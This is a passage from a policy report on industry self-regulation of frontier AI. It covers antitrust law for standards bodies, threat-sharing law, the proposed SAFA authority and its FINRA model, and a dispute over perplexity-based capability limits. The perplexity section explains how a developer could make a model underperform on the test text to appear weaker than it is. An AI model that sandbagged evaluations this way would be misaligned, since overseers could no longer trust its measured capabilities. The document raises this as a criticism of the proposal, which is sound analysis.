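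Access is also unequal outside committees. Model providers had their own workshops during the drafting of the EU code, and the White House showed its draft framework to a few companies but not to the public. Publishing the employers of JTC 21's experts would not change either practice.

### Two committees that reached the Supreme Court

Competition law lets companies challenge some abuses in court. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff that wins can normally collect three times its losses. The Supreme Court applied the act to standards bodies in two cases in the 1980s.

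*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code that the society published and most states had adopted. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay and won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped plan a letter in which McDonnell & Miller asked the society about devices with a time delay. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

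The Court ruled six to three that the society was liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society had never approved the scheme or gained anything from it. The Court also reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to prevent such abuses.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. An expert panel had approved the change, but members at the annual meeting could still reject it. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote against plastic conduit. Allied Tube alone recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

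Allied Tube argued that its campaign was a form of lobbying, which antitrust law generally protects, because state and local governments routinely adopted the code. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. The association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake, and Allied Tube had helped make the association's decision. The company was therefore liable for the harm that the standard itself did in the market.

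For AI companies, *Hydrolevel* matters most when an industry body interprets its own documents. Suppose a start-up protects its model in an unusual way, and one of the body's committees, led by a rival's employee, tells buyers that the method does not meet the body's standard. The start-up could sue the body as well as the rival. Under *Allied Tube*, companies have more freedom to lobby California's legislature for a favourable law than to pack the private committee whose standard the legislature may later use.

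Neither decision stops an engineer from arguing for her employer's approach in a fair process. They would also do little against a standard that is too weak for everyone, because antitrust law protects competition. A vague clause on safety testing that suits all the frontier companies equally may give no competitor a reason to sue.

### Tests, release limits and threat data

Frontier companies face fairly low legal risk when they agree on a method of testing models, provided each remains free to run other tests and decide what to do with the results. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits such as comparable results. The risk rises if the companies also agree not to do business with anyone who fails the test, because this begins to look like a boycott.

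A private agreement to limit releases is riskier. If three companies promised each other not to release models above a certain capability for six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from, an effect antitrust law exists to prevent. A sincere concern for safety might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Companies that want a common limit would take less legal risk by asking Congress to impose it.

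Agreements about safety can also reduce safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler in technical meetings about diesel emissions. The three carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine because it revealed the cartel. AI companies could similarly agree that nobody needs to test beyond a shared minimum, and to outsiders this might look like a consensus on best practice.

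Sharing threat data raises a different problem because a useful warning can contain commercial information. A report on a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may reveal what its developer plans to sell. A list of accounts suspected of copying a model is also a list of customers, and if three companies agree to cut those customers off, a court might call it a boycott. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement helps by restricting the use of shared information to safety and security, but a court would look at what the companies did with it.

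### The legal protections

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to judge standards developers' standards work under the rule of reason. If a developer notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its activities, a successful plaintiff can collect only actual damages instead of three times that amount. These protections don't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or exchanging cost or sales information that the work does not require.

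The act protects the organisation that develops the standard, not the companies that take part, so it would not have helped Allied Tube. To qualify, the organisation must follow procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A group that admits only frontier developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, would have difficulty meeting these requirements.

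The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does protect the companies themselves. Under *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code, two or more private organisations do not violate antitrust law by exchanging signs of a cyber threat, defensive measures or help with a threat for cybersecurity purposes. The law encourages companies to pass warnings along, but receiving a warning does not create a duty to act on it.

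Even with the exemption, the act does not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts, or the exchange of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition, according to the U.S. Code. The act covers only cyber threats, so a warning that hackers are trying to steal model weights fits the exemption well, but a warning about a model's help with pathogens fits it poorly.

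The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) was in force in early December 2026, after a series of short renewals. It first expired on 30 September 2025. In February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively through September 2026 (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Retroactive renewal protects a company that kept sharing information during a gap, but its lawyers could not have counted on renewal at the time.

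The Trump administration and the business groups that asked for ten years support a longer renewal, but it has stalled over an unrelated demand. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced another stopgap bill to extend the act. Paul is due to lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which may make a longer renewal easier.

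### Guidance or immunity

The Frontier Model Forum has asked for legal clarity more than for immunity. In its May 2026 brief, it called for "clearer frameworks and protections" for sharing and said it had designed its own channel to comply with antitrust law. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on antitrust and export controls, and for clarity on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. He did not propose an antitrust exemption for AI safety.

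A broad exemption would make sharing easier, because companies' lawyers would have less reason to delay a warning. But it could also shelter collusion. The Forum's channel is private, and its members are among one another's main competitors. If they used the channel to agree on a ceiling for safety testing, as the carmakers did for exhaust cleaning, a broad exemption could prevent customers and smaller developers from suing even if they found out. Critics have a similar worry about the standards authority that three of the companies plan to found.

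Guidance could remove much of the delay without taking away anyone's right to sue. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2014, when they announced that they did not see antitrust law as a barrier to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. A similar statement on AI could cover jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, with examples of acceptable warnings and of commercial details to leave out. It would not bind courts, so a cautious company might still hesitate.

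If Congress decided that guidance was not enough, it could extend the 2015 act's approach to a short list of AI dangers and keep the exclusions for boycotts, customer lists and competitive plans. It could also require the companies to record what they exchange and let antitrust officials inspect the records. Exchanges about copied models should probably stay outside the exemption unless the copied ability is dangerous in itself, because the companies' commercial interest in acting together is strongest there.

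## When companies set up their own standards authority

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had previously joined outside bodies, were planning one of their own. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 24 September 2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

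The same three companies had already founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft, but the Forum has no announced power over its members, so a company can ignore its reports without breaking a rule. A self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or pays for, sets rules for its members and may punish those that break them. SAFA could make a founder delay a model if it became a strong organisation of this kind, but a weak SAFA would only publish documents.

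### From a July essay to a private plan

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. It would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

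Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to eventually write its own secret tests, so developers could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

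Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something stricter, a government agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration. An administration hostile to licensing could accept Hassabis's version more easily. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, thought it better than direct government control. Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

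For a while the federal part looked likely. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets. The White House drafted an executive order. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it failed to win enough support inside the administration.

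In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account of the same events on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 (2026) blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Both explanations could be true, because officials may have withheld support after hearing from two powerful executives. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

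The founders did not set out to avoid a supervisor. Their talks started before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. As of early December, none of the three appears to have announced a launch date, member list or chief executive.

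### What the authority would do

李 describes four planned tasks:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a developer releases a model
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for auditors

The founders' working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. Their doubts have some basis, since CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job, and Kahn reports that the centre was believed to have lost influence in disputes within the administration. But if SAFA ran its own tests, a developer could have two sets of results for the same model and would prefer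 to publish the more favourable one.

The power to qualify auditors may be the most important of the four. Illinois will require outside audits of large developers from 2028, and few organisations have ever tested a frontier model. If SAFA required auditors to have done so before, which sounds sensible, developers would in effect have chosen their own auditors, because only they can grant access to an unreleased model.

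According to 李, the people under discussion for senior posts include Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Some of those on the list had not heard from the companies, and some may no longer be under consideration. Barnes and Christiano understand model testing about as well as anyone, but both would need to stand aside from some decisions, because METR might apply to SAFA for recognition as an auditor and the OpenAI Foundation is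 tied to OpenAI, which SAFA would assess.

Membership is also unsettled. SAFA would define which models count as frontier models, but the founders do not expect its first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. Its standards could apply to those developers later if their models became capable enough. They would then have to follow rules their competitors wrote or explain to customers why their models had no approval.

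### The broker regulator behind the plan

Hassabis and the three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for American brokers, monitors trading for manipulation, licenses the people who sell securities and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

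FINRA's power comes from federal law. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public must join it, so expulsion generally ends a firm's business with the public. FINRA can also fine and suspend members, who can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, normally after asking the public for comments.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
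|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once testing is compulsory | Not set out |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Approval of rules | The SEC, for most changes | Not specified | Presumably SAFA alone |
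| Board | Public governors outnumber industry's | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Several candidates, no published rules |

On this evidence, SAFA has none of the three features that give FINRA its power. A developer expelled from SAFA would lose some reputation and perhaps a few customers, but it could keep selling its model.

Even with those powers, FINRA has plenty of critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. A former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than proper compliance. Kahn also cites a consultancy's finding that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to label high-risk firms that way, although the consultancy thought at least 13 deserved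 it.

Fines would be a bigger problem in AI, where delay is expensive. Suppose that holding back a model for a month would cost its developer $300 million, and that the authority catches one breach in three. The fine would have to exceed $900 million for breaking the rule to cost more, on average, than obeying it. No group of companies is likely to give a private body the right to fine them that much. Stopping the release would be a more credible penalty, but SAFA could do that only if the developer had agreed to it in a contract or the law required SAFA's approval.

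If Congress made SAFA's approval a condition of selling a model, it would probably need to give a government agency the final decision. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably does not allow a private body to put a firm out of business on its own authority, and the same question would arise with SAFA.

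### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older American industries show what self-regulation can achieve with and without penalties. Both organised after a disaster.

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association later adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and dealing with the public. Every member had to accept the codes, but in the early years the association did not require outside audits to check whether members followed them.

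King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database in which plants must report the chemicals they release. The data covered about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies, most of them outside the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and, because large plants pollute more than small ones, compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They then examined which companies had joined and whether members' relative performance improved faster than that of non-members.

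Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members did not improve faster than non-members. Some tests suggested that members improved more slowly. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of real penalties, which meant a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the effort to others.

The study may understate the programme's benefits. Plants report their own releases, so if membership made managers count more carefully, members would have looked worse than they were. The programme may also have pushed non-members to clean up, which would hide some of its effect. Pollution was also only one of its aims, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that Responsible Care substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages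 the company's own plant and harms its workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, AI companies can probably police themselves fairly well on the theft of model weights, which hurts the owner most, but less well on dangers that mainly affect outsiders, such as help with a biological weapon.

The nuclear industry set up a much stronger body. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by December the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which all of them joined. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives at a meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to sit among peers who know about it.

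INPO's influence rests on financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer made INPO membership a condition of cover and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can also shut a reactor down. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, shows how much the Commission's power matters through the case of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

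American reactors became much more reliable in the decade after Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the Commission tightened its own rules in the same years. The industry also had advantages that AI companies lack. Most electricity companies then had a local monopoly, so one operator could tell another about a mistake without losing customers. Everyone also knew that one more accident could close all the plants, including the well-run ones.

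AI companies share some of that fear, but they compete for the same customers. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so developers know that it can intervene, but a single intervention is a much weaker threat than an agency with inspectors at every site. SAFA as described in September is closer to early Responsible Care than to INPO. It could become more like INPO without a new law if insurers or large customers required developers to join and to share the results of SAFA's assessments.

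### A presidential promise with auditors

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, a wider group of companies made a separate promise. President Trump and six executives signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* at the White House. The executives included Anthropic's Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed a new regulator, signed for Meta and Nvidia.

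Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
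3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

This structure is sensible and resembles how banks divide responsibility for risk. The board committee is probably its most useful part, because without it an auditor's warning can go no further than the manager whose work the auditor criticised. But the auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company designs a filter to block half of all requests for help with malware, and it does so, the filter passes the audit even though the other half get through. To judge whether a control is good enough, an auditor needs a standard from outside the company, and the commitment does not provide one.

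The quoted terms also let each company choose its own auditor and do not require it to publish the findings. The deadlines agreed in December are in an awkward order, since the auditors are due a month before the minimum internal standards they will audit. The auditors will probably also arrive before SAFA has said who is qualified.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Zuckerberg described it to reporters as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step that left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between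 companies would reduce the risks. The commitment is at least more specific than the White House commitments of 2023, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor and set up a board committee.

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are more general still. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles for "responsible development" after a meeting with King Charles III, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed them, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

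### A dispute over what to measure

Any authority that limits frontier models needs a way to tell which models are over the limit. Two of SAFA's founders disagreed about this in public within a week.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

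To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability the model assigned to each word that actually came next. (In practice models predict fragments of words.) For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

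This measure is worth considering because a developer can calculate it with little extra computation while a model is still in training, and experts don't have to invent a new exam for every dangerous skill. It also tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computing power, so a company can roughly predict when the measure will reach a limit. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, led some of the best-known research on this pattern in 2020.

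Kaplan was nonetheless sceptical of the proposal. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with others on the measure. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

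The first and last of these objections are connected. Training a model further by rewarding it for breaking into practice computer systems may make it a far better hacker without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would treat the model the same before and after this training, so a company near the limit could keep adding dangerous abilities this way.

A limit like this is also unusually easy to game. On most tests, a developer wants a high score and has to improve the model or find a way to cheat. Under a limit, the developer wants the model to look weak, and making a model predict badly is much easier than making it predict well. For example, a developer could submit a version with slight extra training that spoils its predictions on the test text but leaves its other skills intact. Testers could reduce the problem by examining the model at a stage they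 choose, but no company has to give them the access they would need.

Kaplan seems right that perplexity should not be the only measure. It might still work as an early warning during training, with tests for specific dangers before release. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover more of what matters, but models soon score close to full marks, so somebody has to keep writing harder tests. A common limit would also carry the antitrust risks of any agreement between competitors to hold back products.

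### The case for the plan and the case against it

The best argument for SAFA is that nobody else is likely to do its work soon. Congress is deadlocked, Trump opposes federal legislation, and CAISI may be too small. The companies have the money, the computers and most of the people who know how to test a frontier model. They could also move quickly. Europe's first AI Act standard took more than three years from request to publication, and a standard on model testing could go out of date several times in that period. Hassabis suggested updating the tests every quarter.

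State law could also give voluntary rules some legal force. If a developer wrote SAFA's testing rule into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53 and then skipped a test, the state could penalise it. The developer could remove the rule first, but it would have to explain the change publicly, which would be embarrassing.

Critics object most to who would be in charge. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His company competes with them, but he raises a fair question about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. A testing requirement that cost $20 million per model would barely affect Google's finances but might stop a smaller firm from releasing anything. Exempting weaker models, as Hassabis proposed, would help start-ups until one of them built a model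 good enough to compete with those of the authority's founding companies.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but allow no industry money into the writing of standards, and leave the tests to independent institutions. They would also tie funding to access in multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Their plan is the most practical of the proposed remedies, but it needs a government or a foundation to pay for the standards, and none has publicly offered.

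Another worry is that SAFA's mere existence could delay regulation. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about a risk by setting up a new organisation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted independent audits and a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. Such a roadmap would be much harder to ignore if it included a date. Hassabis's proposal would make tests compulsory once they had proved effective, but if the companies decide when that is, they could delay it by repeatedly asking for more trials.

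An American body would also have limited reach abroad. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept standards from an organisation that American companies fund, and suggest reserving seats for those governments. Kahn points out that even a compulsory test for models on the US market would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own army.

If the companies publish SAFA's founding documents, those should quickly settle some of this, particularly whether SAFA's staff can publish a failed test of a founding company's model without that company's consent.
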